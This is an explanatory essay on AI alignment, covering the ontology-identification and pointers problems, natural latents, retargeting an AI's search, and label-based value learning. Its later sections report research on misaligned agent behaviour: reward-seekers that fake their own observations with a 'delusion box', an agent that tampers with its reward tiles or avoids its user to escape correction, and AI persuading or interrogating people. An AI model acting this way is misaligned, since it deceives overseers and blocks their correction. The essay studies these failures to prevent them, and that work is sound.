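Discovering nuclear physics would raise a similar question for the diamond maximizer. Its old model had only one kind of carbon atom, but its new one includes both carbon-12, with six neutrons, and carbon-14, with eight. Both form the same chemical bonds. The old definition of diamond doesn't settle whether diamond made of carbon-14 counts, because that depends on what the maximizer is supposed to value.

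Arbital illustrates this problem with chimpanzees. If an ontology contains only whole people and things that clearly aren't people, it's easy to tell which are people. If it instead represents a person as an arrangement of brain regions and abilities, a chimpanzee has some of what makes a person. It can plan and feel empathy, but it has a smaller frontal cortex and no recursive language (in which phrases can contain other phrases). People could agree on all these facts and still disagree about how much to care about chimpanzees. A rule that redefines "person" in terms of brain parts and abilities builds in one answer to that question.

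If an AI redefines "person" during a routine update of its world model, it could undo Yudkowsky's plan to let people's extrapolated wishes decide the status of chimpanzees. The update may add chimpanzees to the extrapolation base (the group whose wishes are extrapolated) before anyone's wishes have been extrapolated. It could also leave out some humans. For example, a definition based on the abilities of a typical adult might exclude newborns.

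One possible response is to separate the clear cases from the doubtful ones. The question posed on Arbital is how a goal could at least attach to carbon-12, then identify the edge cases and refer them to someone. For people, that might mean keeping the goal attached to everyone whom both the old and new models clearly classify as human, and asking about the rest.

Pärnpuu argues that ontology identification is several problems, some much harder than others. The easiest cases have bridge laws, which connect terms in one theory with terms in another, as the molecular theory of heat does. Multiple realizability is harder. Pain, for example, may be one physical state in a human and another in a chimpanzee, or different states of one brain at different times. Context raises other difficulties. Pointing a finger, for example, may be neutral in one culture and an insult in another.

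Under this division, a wish to stop smoking is probably one of the harder cases. Many different brain states could amount to the same wish, so no single physical state could replace it in the AI's goal. Someone who says "I really should quit" may be expressing that wish or just being polite, depending on who is listening.

### Asking the programmers

If a change in its world model left an AI unsure what "carbon" meant, it could ask its programmers. Arbital notes that the AI's goal would then contain a pointer to programmers, which the same change could break. In Arbital's example, the goal describes programmers as made of carbon atoms, but the AI can find only quantum fields. The AI would then be unable to identify its programmers when it needed their advice.

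Defining the programmers through the AI's sensors would avoid this failure. "Whoever appears on this webcam" keeps its meaning when the AI's model of physics changes, because the format of the AI's observations stays the same. But the definition stops working when somebody replaces the webcam, and a definition general enough to cover a new one has to refer to things in the world model again.

Arbital suggests searching the model for something that fits a description, such as the agents that caused the AI's code, and repeating the search after each update. This approach would still work if the model no longer treated carbon atoms as basic, but the search would have to be able to recognize causes and agents in the updated model.

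People could also re-attach the goal by hand. According to Arbital, this might work if programmers could read the changes to the model quickly enough, or if routine changes left some levels of the model intact. The AI would do better to ask the programmers while it still had the old model, because it could still find them in that model. But it might not recognize an update as a shift until later.

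### Goals that learn what they refer to

The diamond example assumes that someone has written the goal directly into a particular ontology. A commenter on Arbital's page objected that the serious proposals instead define the AI's behaviour in terms of its perceptions and leave it to learn what words such as "programmer" refer to. If its physical theory changed, the AI could relearn the word the same way it first learned it. More likely, its beliefs about the referent would change along with its beliefs about physics, much as chemists went on talking about carbon after they learned about nuclei.

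On this view, the problem arises only because the diamond example is so simple that people are tempted to write down a model of the world and say what diamond is. Six months later, after several discussions, the commenter still thought the objection was serious and added that the philosopher Nick Bostrom had apparently reached it independently. The commenter agreed that getting agents to care about things in the real world is a real problem, but called the diamond example a strange way to approach it.

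This is a convincing answer to the atoms-only AI. A system that has learned "person" from a vast number of examples is unlikely to lose the concept when it learns some quantum mechanics. But relearning depends on examples, and several concepts in a new model can fit the old examples equally well. If the examples included many humans and many tables but no chimpanzees, both "human" and "animal that can plan and feel empathy" might fit. Which concept the system learns then depends on its own tendency to prefer some concepts over others, and that tendency may not match people's.

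The goal also has to use the concept that the system has learned. A commenter on *Reward function design* observes that the mathematics in proposals for AI motivation usually leaves out how to identify which latent variables in a learned model correspond to a human or to a human's desires.

### When a concept splinters

Armstrong's *Generalised models*, a series of posts on the mathematics of changing models, treats such cases as examples of model splintering, in which a concept that was clear in one imperfect model becomes ambiguous when a system moves to another. For example, a litre of gas at standard temperature and pressure is a single situation under the ideal gas law, but a model that accounts for the size of molecules distinguishes a litre of nitrogen from a litre of oxygen.

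In Armstrong's formal version, a model consists of a set of features, a set of environments in which it applies, and probabilities that connect the features. A refinement is a better model that covers at least the same environments. To carry a reward function over, the system looks for one on the new features that gives the same value as the old one in every environment the old model covered. Many functions may meet this condition, and the reward splinters if several natural candidates disagree in environments that only the refined model covers.

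His example is a factory that handles "rubes", which are smooth red cubes, and "bleggs", which are furry blue eggs. An AI gets a point for every red object. When its model adds shape and texture, the reward could equally be a point for every cube or every smooth object, or a mix of these rules with weights that add up to 1. All these rules give the same total as long as every object is a rube or a blegg, but a furry red cube would earn a point under the rule for red objects and none under the rule for smooth ones.

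More detail doesn't always cause this trouble. If the new model distinguishes red from reddish purple, but every object of either colour is a rube, the old reward extends to the new model in an obvious way.

A series of small changes can conceal a splintering. Suppose every red object in the factory was a cube, but the AI's model recorded only colour. When the AI leaves the factory, it naturally goes on counting red objects. When it later adds shape to its model, counting red objects still seems natural, even though the original reward might have been about cubes. Armstrong therefore recommends comparing a new model with the model of the training environment, because comparing it with the previous model would miss the ambiguity. Similarly, an AI that had learned about people only from living human bodies could go through many small updates without anyone asking whether a human body was what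 mattered.

Once the system detects a splintering, it could ask people for guidance or act more cautiously. *Reward splintering for AI design* treats happiness as a bundle of features that usually occur together but may stop doing so. People have preferences about how to extend such concepts, including consistency, simplicity and respect for the individual. The post proposes that an AI apply these preferences and, when they allow several answers, use a conservative mix of those answers.

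One reader pointed out to Armstrong that a classifier can fail even when its model hasn't changed. If it has seen only black cats and white dogs, it may learn to sort animals by colour and then mistake a white cat for a dog. The reader also doubted that any measure of uncertainty would catch every dangerous situation. Armstrong replied that detection is a matter of degree, and that he was more interested in how an AI could handle such situations automatically.

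### Learning a boundary from easy cases

The Alignment Research Center's report *Eliciting latent knowledge* asks how to train a predictive model to report facts that a camera doesn't show, such as that somebody has tampered with the camera. Ideally, people could label some easy cases and a machine could find the same concept inside a more capable model. One response to the report argues that such an automatic method would have to do something implausible to provide even modest guarantees.

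The argument concerns a yes-or-no question, such as whether a diamond is still in a vault. People label only the cases they can judge perfectly. Given a suitable predictor, the method must then find a rule that never answers "yes" when the truth is "no", and that correctly answers "yes" in at least one case people couldn't judge. Because the rule's "yes" answers are always correct, the new cases can be added to the labelled ones and the method can run again. If a suitable predictor is available at every stage, the process can stop only at a rule that answers every case correctly. A small set of ordinary cases would then determine what the concept means in all cases.

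According to the response, this is suspicious because extending a concept to strange cases often depends on what people want it for. If surgery turned a dog into its exact mirror image, down to the molecules, its organs would all work, but it couldn't live on any food on Earth and would soon starve. Few people would call that dog healthy, yet nobody would mind if the diamond in the vault were replaced by its mirror image. Labels on ordinary dogs and diamonds contain no information about this difference.

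This does not prove impossibility. The response describes itself as early-stage work and doesn't show that the repeated process would ever reach the complete rule. Critics replied that the method begins with questions that have objective answers and ends with questions whose meaning depends on human values. They also suggested that it could answer "ambiguous" in strange cases. The response had argued that knowing when to stop also requires knowledge of people's values. For example, moving or rotating a dog is harmless but mirror-imaging it is fatal, although all three are simple geometric operations.

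For the diamond, answering "ambiguous" may be good enough, because an AI that only has to protect it can choose plans that keep it intact in the vault and never has to decide whether diamond dust would count. The AI has less room to avoid ambiguous cases when it determines who belongs in an extrapolation base. Cryonics patients and newborns exist whatever the AI plans, and if it declines to classify them, it leaves them out.

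## Whether an AI's concepts match human ones

Children learn the word "dog" from a handful of examples, although an enormous number of other concepts would fit them. A one-megabyte picture contains eight million bits, so there are 2^8,000,000 possible pictures, and 2 to the power of that number of ways to sort them into dogs and everything else. *Natural Latents: The Concepts*, a blog post about how minds come to share concepts, infers that labels contribute very little to learning a concept. A child must have noticed a few candidate groups before anyone named them, and adults must have noticed roughly the same groups, or the child would attach the word to the wrong one.

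If an AI notices those groups too, people could point it at human beings with a few examples, without a definition. One reader of the post thought earlier learning explains much of how quickly the child learns, since by the time she meets a dog she already knows about animals, heads and legs. That is compatible with the argument, but it would require the AI's concepts of heads and legs to match ours too.

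### The natural abstraction hypothesis

Wentworth, who posed the pointers problem, has spent several years on the hypothesis that they would match. *What is the "natural abstraction hypothesis"?* gives its premises in plain words:

- Most of the detail in a physical system makes no difference far away from it, so a short summary captures whatever matters elsewhere.
- These summaries are the high-level concepts that people ordinarily use.
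- Many kinds of mind, including artificial ones, learn to use approximately the same summaries.

A gas in a sealed box is the standard example. Collisions between molecules amplify any uncertainty about their motion, and soon only the energy, the number of molecules and the volume help anyone predict what the gas will do. In *The Plan* (2025), Wentworth stresses that this is a fact about the gas, so it holds for a human, an alien or a superintelligence. But people are not much like gases, because a remark the smoker heard at fourteen may still affect what she does at forty, and a summary of her without such details might omit too much.

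Chan, Lang and Jenner (2023), in *Natural Abstractions*, separate the general hypothesis from Wentworth's mathematical description of the shared concepts. They also criticize the research programme's progress and its relevance to alignment. Wentworth largely accepted that some central claims lacked theoretical support. He had assumed from experience with physics that the summaries would be short, but he now thinks this is arguably false in general.

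### Natural latents

The mathematics has since become more exact. Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, consider two agents who make the same predictions about two sets of observations, X₁ and X₂, but may explain them with different latent variables. They call a latent Λ natural if it meets two conditions:

- Mediation: X₁ and X₂ are independent given Λ, so P[X₁, X₂ | Λ] = P[X₁ | Λ] · P[X₂ | Λ].
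- Redundancy: each set of observations determines Λ by itself. In the approximate version, H(Λ | X₁) and H(Λ | X₂) are both at most a small number ε, where H is the uncertainty that remains, in bits.

Suppose someone flips a coin of unknown bias p in two batches of 10,000. Once the bias is known, the first batch doesn't help predict the second, so mediation holds exactly. The proportion of heads in each batch has a standard error of √(p(1 − p)/10,000), which is at most 0.005. Either batch alone therefore estimates the bias to about ±0.005, so redundancy nearly holds.

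With three single flips instead of the batches, there is no natural latent. A natural latent would have to be recoverable from the first flip, so it could contain no more information than that flip, and nobody can recover the first flip from the other two.

No finite number of flips determines the bias exactly, so Wentworth and Lorell calculate an error for a simpler question, whether heads or tails came up more often in the first batch. They use batches of 1,000 flips and treat every bias from 0 to 1 as equally likely. Someone who has seen only the second batch has an average uncertainty of 0.058 bits about which side came up more often in the first, mostly because of coins that are close to fair. With batches of 10,000, the uncertainty would fall to about a third of that.

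Their central theorem is that any latent that satisfies mediation determines any latent that satisfies redundancy. This is because the mediating latent must contain everything the two batches have in common, including any quantity that each batch reveals separately. In the approximate version, the bias should determine the majority to within the mediation error plus twice the redundancy error, which here is 0 + 2 × 0.058, or about 0.12 bits.

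If a person's concept is a natural latent, it is a function of whatever latent the AI uses, provided that the AI's latent also makes the observations independent. This guarantees that the translation f missing from the pointers problem exists for that concept. Wentworth and Lorell also prove that no weaker condition on the person's concept guarantees this. The AI might use the raw record of either batch as its latent, so a concept that must be computable from any permitted latent must be computable from each record alone.

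The theorem assumes that the person and the AI agree on their predictions and on how to divide the observations into two parts, and that the AI's latent fully explains the connection between those parts. It assumes nothing about the AI's architecture or what the AI learned elsewhere. The theorem also doesn't provide the translation between the AI's concepts and the person's. For example, a list of 10,000 coin flips contains the coin's bias, but to extract it, someone has to know to count the heads.

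### Whether a human being is a natural latent

A human being seems to meet both conditions fairly well. We can tell that the smoker is human from her face, her voice or her DNA, and once we know this, her voice gives us little more evidence that she has hands. *The Concepts* describes individual dogs in this way, and then dogs in general. A single dog may have three legs, so it doesn't show what dogs are usually like, but either of two random sets of 1,000 dogs would.

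This gives the AI a cluster of similar things without a boundary around it. According to the post, the statistics that characterize the cluster define "dogs" precisely, and no boundary is needed. That may be enough for a speaker, but an extrapolation base has to include or exclude each individual, and the statistics of typical humans don't determine whether to include a chimpanzee.

A reader of *The Concepts* objected that redundancy fails at the level of atoms. An atom in a given state could belong to a dog, a cat or an elephant, because what makes something a dog is how its atoms are arranged. The reply conceded that this was an active problem. Requiring every atom to reveal the dog is too strict, but requiring only that the dog remain recognizable after losing any single atom is too weak, since we would still recognize it after losing many. One idea was to require that most random samples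 of 2% of the atoms reveal the dog, but the obvious way to formalize this doesn't work.

Which latents are natural also depends on what the AI observes. If it sees only the purchases on the sisters' shared account, the composite customer is a better candidate for a natural latent than either sister, because the household's tastes explain what one year's shopping has in common with the next and can be inferred from either year alone. If the AI had video from their flat, it would have reason to represent two people.

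### Whether her wish to quit is one

Her wish to quit is harder to recover. Whether she smokes on Tuesday tells us little about that wish, like a single coin flip, because a woman who badly wants to quit may still smoke, and one who doesn't may have run out of cigarettes. As in the coin example, we can split a year into halves of about 180 evenings. If she smokes on 80% of evenings, and the evenings are roughly independent, we can estimate that rate from either half to about ±0.03. Her smoking rate is therefore a reasonable natural latent, but it measures her habit rather than her wish to quit.

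Recording what a smoker says as well as what she does doesn't settle what she wants. If she says she wants to quit but keeps smoking, one model could treat her as merely polite and another as sincere but with poor self-control. The two models could share a natural latent, her pattern of words and actions, and still differ on which wish it reflects.

Better observations would help. Suppose a doctor offers her nicotine patches in March, a friend offers to hide her cigarettes in October, and she eagerly accepts both times. The two models predict different responses to those offers, so observations from either half of the year would be good evidence of her wish. But wishes also change, and if she has a health scare in July, observations from the first half of the year are no longer good evidence of what she wants in the second.

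*Why Care About Natural Latents?* proposes natural latents as a way to approach the pointers problem but doesn't claim that every human concept is a natural latent. According to the paper, everyday concepts such as cars and trees are probably more complicated structures built out of several natural latents.

A commenter on *The Plan* argued that concepts such as love and humour depend on the kind of mind that has them, and may be less natural for an AI. *The Concepts* partly answers this in its discussion of laws. People invented laws, but an alien who watched many courts and police officers would find the same laws reflected in all of them. Humour also appears in many conversations, so modelling it would help an AI predict people, whether or not the AI finds anything funny.

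How people's values would develop with reflection also depends on their mental architecture, and the commenter doubts that an AI would form the concept of coherent extrapolated volition unless somebody taught it. This is harder to answer than the commenter's other point. An AI might learn humour from existing examples, but nobody has yet gone through that reflection, so there is no record of its results to learn from.

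### What trained networks have in common

In 2024, Huh and colleagues proposed the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, the idea that as models become more capable, they converge toward a shared statistical representation of the world, despite differences in architecture and training data. The researchers compared models by checking whether the models placed the same items close together. For example, an image model and a language model match by this measure if photographs that the image model places close together have captions that the language model also places close together.

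*Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) calls the evidence that representations converge, even between models and the human brain, "already overwhelming", but says there is no consensus on what they converge to. *Brain-Language Model Alignment* (2025) starts from the hypothesis that models converge on a shared representation of reality, and predicts that if brains share it too, whatever makes models converge should also make them more like brains.

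The usual similarity scores can be misleading. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, found that making a network deeper or wider can by itself raise its score. They corrected for this by using random permutations of the data to estimate the score expected by chance. After the correction, measures that compare the whole arrangement of items lost most of their apparent convergence, while measures based on which items are nearest neighbours kept theirs, including across text and images. The networks' representations therefore matched in which items were neighbours but not in how far apart those neighbours were.

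*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) points out that the contrast is harder to interpret because the two groups of measures differ in what they compare as well as in scale. The calibration may also be responsible for the contrast. Researchers often compare many pairs of layers from two networks and report the best match. In *From Plato to Aristotle*, Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) show that calibrating this best-match score can by itself remove the global trend, so they regard global convergence as an open question.

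If two networks place the same items near each other, that would help somewhat in finding where they represent people. For example, if both place the smoker's remark about quitting nearest to a friend's remark about dieting, a researcher who understood one network could use this to find the corresponding place in the other. But both networks might group the remarks because they are typical New Year's resolutions, so the match would not show that either network represents the wish behind them.

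Some of the agreement may also come from the training data, since today's models learn largely from text and pictures that humans made. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) criticizes the inference from convergence to a single underlying reality, and suggests that a stronger version of the hypothesis may have to include how a system uses its representations in a task. If the agreement does come from human data, that would be good for alignment, because the AI needs human concepts. It would be less reassuring about an AI that learned mostly from its own experiments.

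### How people come to care about people

Most people care about their families, although no one is born with a concept of a family. Some process attaches their motivation to a concept they learn, and a designer would similarly like to attach an AI's motivation to a concept it learns.

Turner (2022) argues in *Human values and biases are inaccessible to the genome* that genes can't directly connect circuits to the concepts a brain learns. They could connect a detector for cute faces to retinal nerve cells, because those cells are in a predictable place. But nobody could predict where in a brain the concept of family will form or how neurons will encode it, so genes can't build a circuit that fires whenever someone thinks about their family. Designers have the same problem with an AI, because they can't write a program that reads its concept of a tree before they train it.

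Turner extends the argument to changes of ontology. When a child learns that animals are made of cells, genes can't detect the change and then trigger a routine to reattach the child's concern for animals. Yet children usually go on loving their pets, so something simpler or more general than a special routine probably keeps the concern attached.

Perhaps concepts form in predictable positions relative to one another, and genes use this. Turner replies that people blind from birth develop very different functional areas in the brain and still care about others. This seems suggestive but not decisive, because a differently arranged brain could have the same relations among concepts. Turner first put the chance that genes reach such thoughts directly at less than 4%, raised it to 8% after a discussion, and later lowered it to 3%.

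One commenter thought that evolution never needed to search a learned model, because organisms without nervous systems already had control systems that made them seek food and avoid danger. When brains evolved, these older systems influenced them through internal senses such as hunger, and the brain learned which things in the world made the hunger go away. In another commenter's account, genes specify a simple circuit that roughly matches the intended concept early in learning, and a learned circuit gradually replaces it. Steven Byrnes, who studies how to align brain-like AIs, proposes that innate circuits come to respond to thoughts of other people in a similar way. A crude detector of someone's presence trains a learned detector, which can then respond to the mere thought of that person.

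On these accounts, genes need to specify very little. A commenter on *The heritability of human values* guesses that describing our innate reward circuitry would take thousands of lines of pseudocode, while describing everything an adult likes and wants would take millions or billions. The second commenter's example of the handover is imprinting, in which a newly hatched bird learns whom to follow. This method can go wrong, since a gosling that hatches next to a person may follow that person.

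The human case is encouraging because humans reliably come to care about real people, without anyone having defined "person". But natural selection removed failures over many generations, and Turner notes that nobody can run many similar highly capable AIs and select among them by their effects on the world. And if we take the spread of genes as the target, evolution did not produce people who reliably pursue it, since they care about their friends and use contraception.

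### Making a learned concept the goal

With good enough tools for reading a trained network, designers might not need such an indirect method. In *How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment*, Wentworth (2022) proposes to "retarget the search". The proposal assumes that the AI has an internal concept of a suitable target, such as what its user intends, and that it plans with a general search process that can work toward any target. Designers would find both and make the concept the target of the search. Training would then no longer have to produce the right goal by itself.

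Wentworth expects that designers would have to build the target from the AI's concepts and set it repeatedly during training. He guesses that "user intention" will be easier to express this way than "human values". Byrnes favours a version for brain-like AI, in which designers find concepts in the AI's world model and set by hand how good or bad the AI considers each one. In 2024, Seth Herd grouped such methods as "goals selected from learned knowledge" and offered them as an alternative to alignment by reinforcement learning, in which a system learns its goals from rewards.

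Several commenters on Wentworth's proposal doubted that a capable AI would have a search process that anyone could redirect. If an AI considers ten plans and picks the best, most of the work goes into producing those ten, and changing the criterion for the final choice wouldn't improve them. One commenter cited Stockfish, a chess program that combines search with knowledge specialized for winning. Much of that knowledge, including its table of solved endgames, would be useless if the goal were instead to keep as many pawns as possible.

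Wentworth replied that some shortcuts work for many goals, as straight-line distance is a helpful guide in a maze wherever the exit is. He also pointed out that people can be given quite arbitrary tasks, such as a colleague's tasks of finding housing for 13 people at two days' notice and shipping books abroad by Christmas. *Searching for Goals* reports a small test of the idea on an agent in a toy environment. The experimenters could at least partly redirect the agent's reflexes toward other goals, but they found no long-range planning to redirect. The result is weak evidence about large systems, but it shows that an agent can pursue a goal without the kind of search that the proposal needs.

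Even with a redirectable search, a concept that is good enough for prediction may not be good enough to be a goal. Suppose an AI's concept of the smoker's considered wishes misjudges one plan in a thousand, which would rarely matter in everyday prediction. If the AI scores a million plans and carries out the one with the highest score, it will misjudge about a thousand of them, and if some of those errors are large overestimates, one of the overestimated plans will probably score highest. This is another example of Goodhart's law, because the search selects for the concept's errors.

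*The Pointer Resolution Problem* makes the related point that an AI may have the right concept but only in a very fuzzy form. A fuzzy idea of what a person would want after years of reflection can be good enough for prediction, since nothing the AI observes depends on the details, but a planner can exploit every gap in that idea.

Wentworth shares some of this worry. He doesn't think the method is robust enough to try on a superintelligence, where a slightly wrong target could be fatal, and he wants a target that fails gracefully. This may favor "user intention", because an AI that aims at what its user intends has some reason to stop when she objects. The AI would still have to distinguish her intention from the visible signs of it. A reader of *The Concepts* warned that if "good" is a natural abstraction, then so is "seems superficially good but is actually bad", and that a researcher looking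 for one inside a network could easily pick out a mixture of the two.

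## The person or the evidence about the person

Suppose a clinic wants an AI to learn what its patients want. A patient who smokes every evening types "I'd like to quit" into the clinic's chat. A rater paid to judge such messages decides that she means it and clicks "yes", and the software stores a 1. The clinic intends the 1 to point to her wish. But the 1 is also evidence of the click, the rater's judgement and the patient's message, and an AI that learns from it could take any of these as its target instead.

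*Look where I'm pointing, not at my finger* (Yudkowsky, 2016) illustrates this problem with strawberries. One person places objects on a pedestal in front of an AI's webcam, and another presses a button when she sees a strawberry there. The designers want the AI to learn to put strawberries on the pedestal. But a realistic plastic strawberry would also lead her to press the button, and a small robot could press it without her. The "finger" in the title is her judgement and her hand on the button, which the designers use to point at the strawberry.

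Arbital's *Identifying causal goal concepts from sensory data* distinguishes two kinds of concept an AI might learn. A sensory goal concept is about the data itself, such as a pattern of pixels, while a causal goal concept is about something that caused the data, such as a strawberry. An AI could satisfy a sensory goal concept by holding a picture in front of its webcam. The clinic needs a causal concept, but that isn't enough, because the rater's judgement is also a cause of the stored label.

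### Why later links predict the labels better

The chain runs from her wish to her message, then to the rater's judgement, the click and the stored label. Her wish affects the label only through the later links, so a good model of the rater already includes its effect, but a model of her wish alone can't account for the rater's mistakes. In Yudkowsky's example, the person at the button slips on a banana peel and accidentally labels a scarf as a strawberry, an error that the slip explains and no fact about strawberries could.

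We can measure this advantage in bits. Suppose 1% of the labels are wrong, and consider the hypothesis that each label records what she wants with a 1% chance of error. Under this hypothesis, a correct label takes log₂(1/0.99), or 0.0145 bits, to encode, and a wrong one takes log₂(1/0.01), or 6.64 bits. The average is 0.99 × 0.0145 + 0.01 × 6.64, or about 0.081 bits per label, which adds up to 81 bits over 1,000 labels and about 8,080 bits over 100,000.

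A rival hypothesis that predicts the labelling process perfectly, including the slips, avoids this penalty. But it is more complicated, so a learner biased towards simple hypotheses initially gives more weight to "what she wants". If the rival takes 5,000 extra bits to describe, it is still about 4,900 bits behind after 1,000 labels. The two are even at about 62,000 labels, and after 100,000 the rival is about 3,080 bits ahead.

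The extra complexity may be much smaller for a capable AI. Its world model may already include the raters because modeling them helps it predict other things, so the rival hypothesis only has to refer to them. Singling out one variable among a billion takes about 30 bits. If the rival needs one more such reference than the intended goal, about 370 labels are enough to offset the difference. This fits Yudkowsky's warning that the problem may appear late, when an AI that learned about strawberries early in its development comes to understand the psychology of the person at the button.

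No real hypothesis would predict every error. Suppose all the errors occur in the last 5% of each shift, when raters are tired and get one label in five wrong. An AI that knows the time but can't tell which of those labels are wrong still needs an average of 0.036 bits per label. It saves about 45 bits per 1,000 labels, instead of the 81 it would save by predicting every error. If the AI found no pattern in the errors, it would save nothing, and the simpler hypothesis would keep its advantage.

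The argument therefore depends on errors having causes that the AI can discover. Errors about other people's wants probably have such causes, since a rater who mistakes politeness for sincerity is likely to repeat the mistake. These errors probably also affect more than 1% of labels. If 10% of labels are wrong, encoding each label under "what she wants" takes 0.47 bits.

### Three starting points for extrapolation

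If an AI is asked what the woman would want if she knew more and thought longer, it could start from her mind, her recorded statements or the rater's picture of her. If it starts from the statements, it predicts what someone who writes like her would type after reading more about smoking. If it starts from the rater's picture, it predicts what the person the rater imagines would want. A rater who thinks of her as a typical smoker would lead the AI to predict what a better-informed typical smoker would want, and to miss whatever is unusual about her.

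These starting points often lead to similar results, but some events separate them:

| Event | Her mind | Her recorded statements | The rater's picture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone edits her old messages | Stays the same | Change | Changes if the rater reads the edited version |
| She dies | No longer exists | Stay the same | Stays the same until the rater hears |
| A persuader gets her to say she is happy smoking | May or may not change | Change | Probably changes |

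After the woman dies, an AI that uses the record or the rater's picture of her could go on extrapolating as if she were still alive. An AI that points to the woman herself has to consider whether she still belongs in the extrapolation base, the set of people whose wishes are extrapolated. Yudkowsky's plan leaves the dead out of that set.

The persuader is the most difficult case. Suppose a tobacco company's chatbot wears her down until she writes that she has no wish to quit. If she is only tired of arguing, she still has the wish, and a correct pointer to her mind will find it. If the chatbot has changed what she wants, the same pointer will find the new wish. Designers then need a rule about which influences count, perhaps based on what she would have wanted without the chatbot or whether she would endorse the change after reflection. The AI itself could also be the persuader if its reward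 depends on what she says.

### An agent that controls its own evidence

*Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (Ring and Orseau, 2011) examines an extreme version of this. An agent has a "delusion box" that can replace any of its observations before it sees them. The agent writes the box's program as part of its action, as if the clinic's AI could write the woman's messages itself.

They compare four kinds of agent, three of which use the box. The reward-seeking agent sets its reward signal to the maximum. The goal-seeking agent, whose goal is defined by observations, shows itself the shortest sequence of observations that counts as success. The agent that seeks correct predictions shows itself something predictable.

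Let P be the reward-seeker's probability that the box exists, and let r be the average reward it expects without using the box, where 1 is the maximum. Using the box is worth at least P. Leaving it alone is worth at most Pr + (1 − P), so the agent uses the box once P exceeds 1/(2 − r). If r is 0.8, the threshold is about 0.83. A higher r raises the threshold, but the agent can explore until it is almost certain that the box exists.

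The fourth agent seeks knowledge, and Ring and Orseau argue that the optimal version of it won't use the box consistently. It gains most from observations it can't predict, and feeding itself its own program's output would stop it learning about the more complicated world outside. This is of limited help to the clinic, because such an agent would study the woman closely but have no reason to help her.

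Hibbard (2011) notes in *Model-based Utility Functions* that people care about things they aren't observing, as he does about his dogs when they rest out of sight in the kitchen. He therefore proposes that an agent first infer a model of its environment from its actions and observations, then calculate expected utility from the state of the model.

Hibbard demonstrates the idea in an environment with three hidden yes-or-no variables. The agent normally observes two of them and receives utility for matching its action to the third. It can replace its observations with anything, but then it can no longer follow the hidden sequence, which has a 1% chance of a random disturbance at each step. After 100 steps without observations, the chance that the sequence has run undisturbed is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%, and in the long run the agent can do no better than guess. Hibbard proves that this agent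 does not replace its observations.

That removes the incentive to fake evidence in this example, though Hibbard acknowledges that he argues from examples and has no proof for a broad class of agents. He also notes that in a perfectly predictable environment, an agent that had learned an accurate model would no longer need to observe anything. *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions* adds that the approach requires an accurate model, but that an agent with an inaccurate one has simpler problems, just as someone who mistakes a pistol for a hair dryer may shoot himself while trying to dry his hair.

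Pointing to the right person is a separate step. In one of Hibbard's examples, utility is 1 when John Smith is healthy and 0 otherwise. The designer specifies John Smith by a name and address, a description or some pictures, and the agent looks for a match in its learned model. Hibbard assumes that an algorithm can do this matching. If the match is "whoever the clinic's file describes as John Smith", the agent will observe the world carefully but may still promote the health of whoever fits the file, even if that person isn't John Smith.

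### Removing the reason to interfere

*Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019) gives a general way to check whether an agent could have a reason to interfere with its evidence. It uses causal influence diagrams, in which nodes represent the agent's decisions, its rewards and everything else, and arrows represent causal influence. The agent can gain reward by influencing something only if that thing lies on a path from a decision to a reward. If the clinic's AI earns reward from stored labels, one such path runs from its replies through the woman's next message and the rater's click to the reward. A diagram can rule out an incentive but can't prove that one exists, because an arrow shows only that one thing may affect another.

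The running example is a small grid in which an agent should push diamonds into a goal area, but its reward function initially rewards rocks by mistake. A user will correct the mistake if the agent walks past, but the agent can also change the rewards itself by stepping on certain tiles. An ordinary reward-maximizer uses these tiles to make both rocks and diamonds rewarding, and collects everything.

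An agent that judges the future by its current reward function gains nothing from those tiles, but it may avoid the user, because a correction would make its future self stop collecting rocks. If it ignores that effect when planning, it lets the user correct it and then collects diamonds. The clinic would likewise want its AI to accept the correction if the woman said it had misunderstood her.

In direct learning, one of the designs Everitt and colleagues discuss, reward depends on what the user really wants, and her messages are only evidence of it. The agent would gain nothing by faking her messages, but it would have a reason to make them more informative. They warn that an agent might forcefully interrogate someone to learn more about her preferences.

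Direct learning needs a rule for how likely each message is, given each possible wish. The agent can't learn this rule from its data, because it never observes a wish, so the designer has to supply it. One proposal is to assume that the user is roughly rational, meaning that she usually does what serves her goals. If the evidence is her behaviour and she smokes every evening, an agent using this rule would probably infer that she wants to smoke. The rule also doesn't account for tampering, so the agent could misinterpret a message that somebody has edited.

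The other design uses a counterfactual reward, the reward function that the user would have given the agent if it had followed a fixed, harmless policy. If the clinic's AI talked her out of quitting, its reward would still depend on what she would have said had it followed the harmless policy. This works well when the AI itself is the persuader, but it doesn't help with the tobacco company's chatbot, which would have persuaded her in either case. Everitt and colleagues add that the agent may ignore a genuine correction if the user wouldn't have made it under the harmless policy.

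Everitt and colleagues also examine Hibbard's idea of basing reward on the agent's beliefs. This works only if the reward function interprets those beliefs correctly. One model might represent 90% confidence that something is true as (0.9, 0.1), and a later model might represent the same belief as (0.1, 0.9). A reward function that still read the numbers in the old order would encourage the opposite behaviour. Everitt and colleagues leave open how to specify a good reward function.

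### Concepts learned from labels

Designers who can't write that function by hand might have the AI learn it. Demski's *Stable Pointers to Value II* uses the example of building bridges. The AI learns a world model purely by trying to predict well. Separately, it uses labelled examples to train a classifier to identify which states of the model count as building a bridge. The classifier should reject a video of a bridge, because nobody has built one.

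But people labelled the training examples, so "the situations that people labelled as bridge-building for this system" fits them at least as well as the intended concept. More examples of fake bridges can't separate the two, because separating them would take an example labelled both positive and negative. One commenter found this frustrating, because the AI has a good model of the world and people have pointed at the right things in it, yet the AI may still learn the category of things that cause people to point.

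Demski suggests having people judge the AI's hypotheses as well as its examples. They could, for instance, classify an imaginary bridge in a world with no labellers. The clinic might similarly ask about a woman who wants to quit but has never told anyone. If raters say she wants to quit, this counts against the hypothesis that wanting means being recorded as wanting. But people would have to understand the AI's description of each case, which Demski regards as a large problem of its own. The hypothesis "whatever raters say about the cases we describe" would also still fit the answers, since they come from raters.

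An experiment might not help. If Yudkowsky's AI pressed the button with no strawberry in sight, the result would confirm that pressing the button produces a positive label. Yudkowsky suggests that the AI should instead describe the alternative goals and ask which one people meant. He also suggests that the AI stay close to the labelled cases, perhaps by buying the same brand of strawberry from the same supermarket. That is sensible for strawberries but doesn't suit extrapolation, because what the woman would want after years of reflection isn't close to any case that a rater has labelled.

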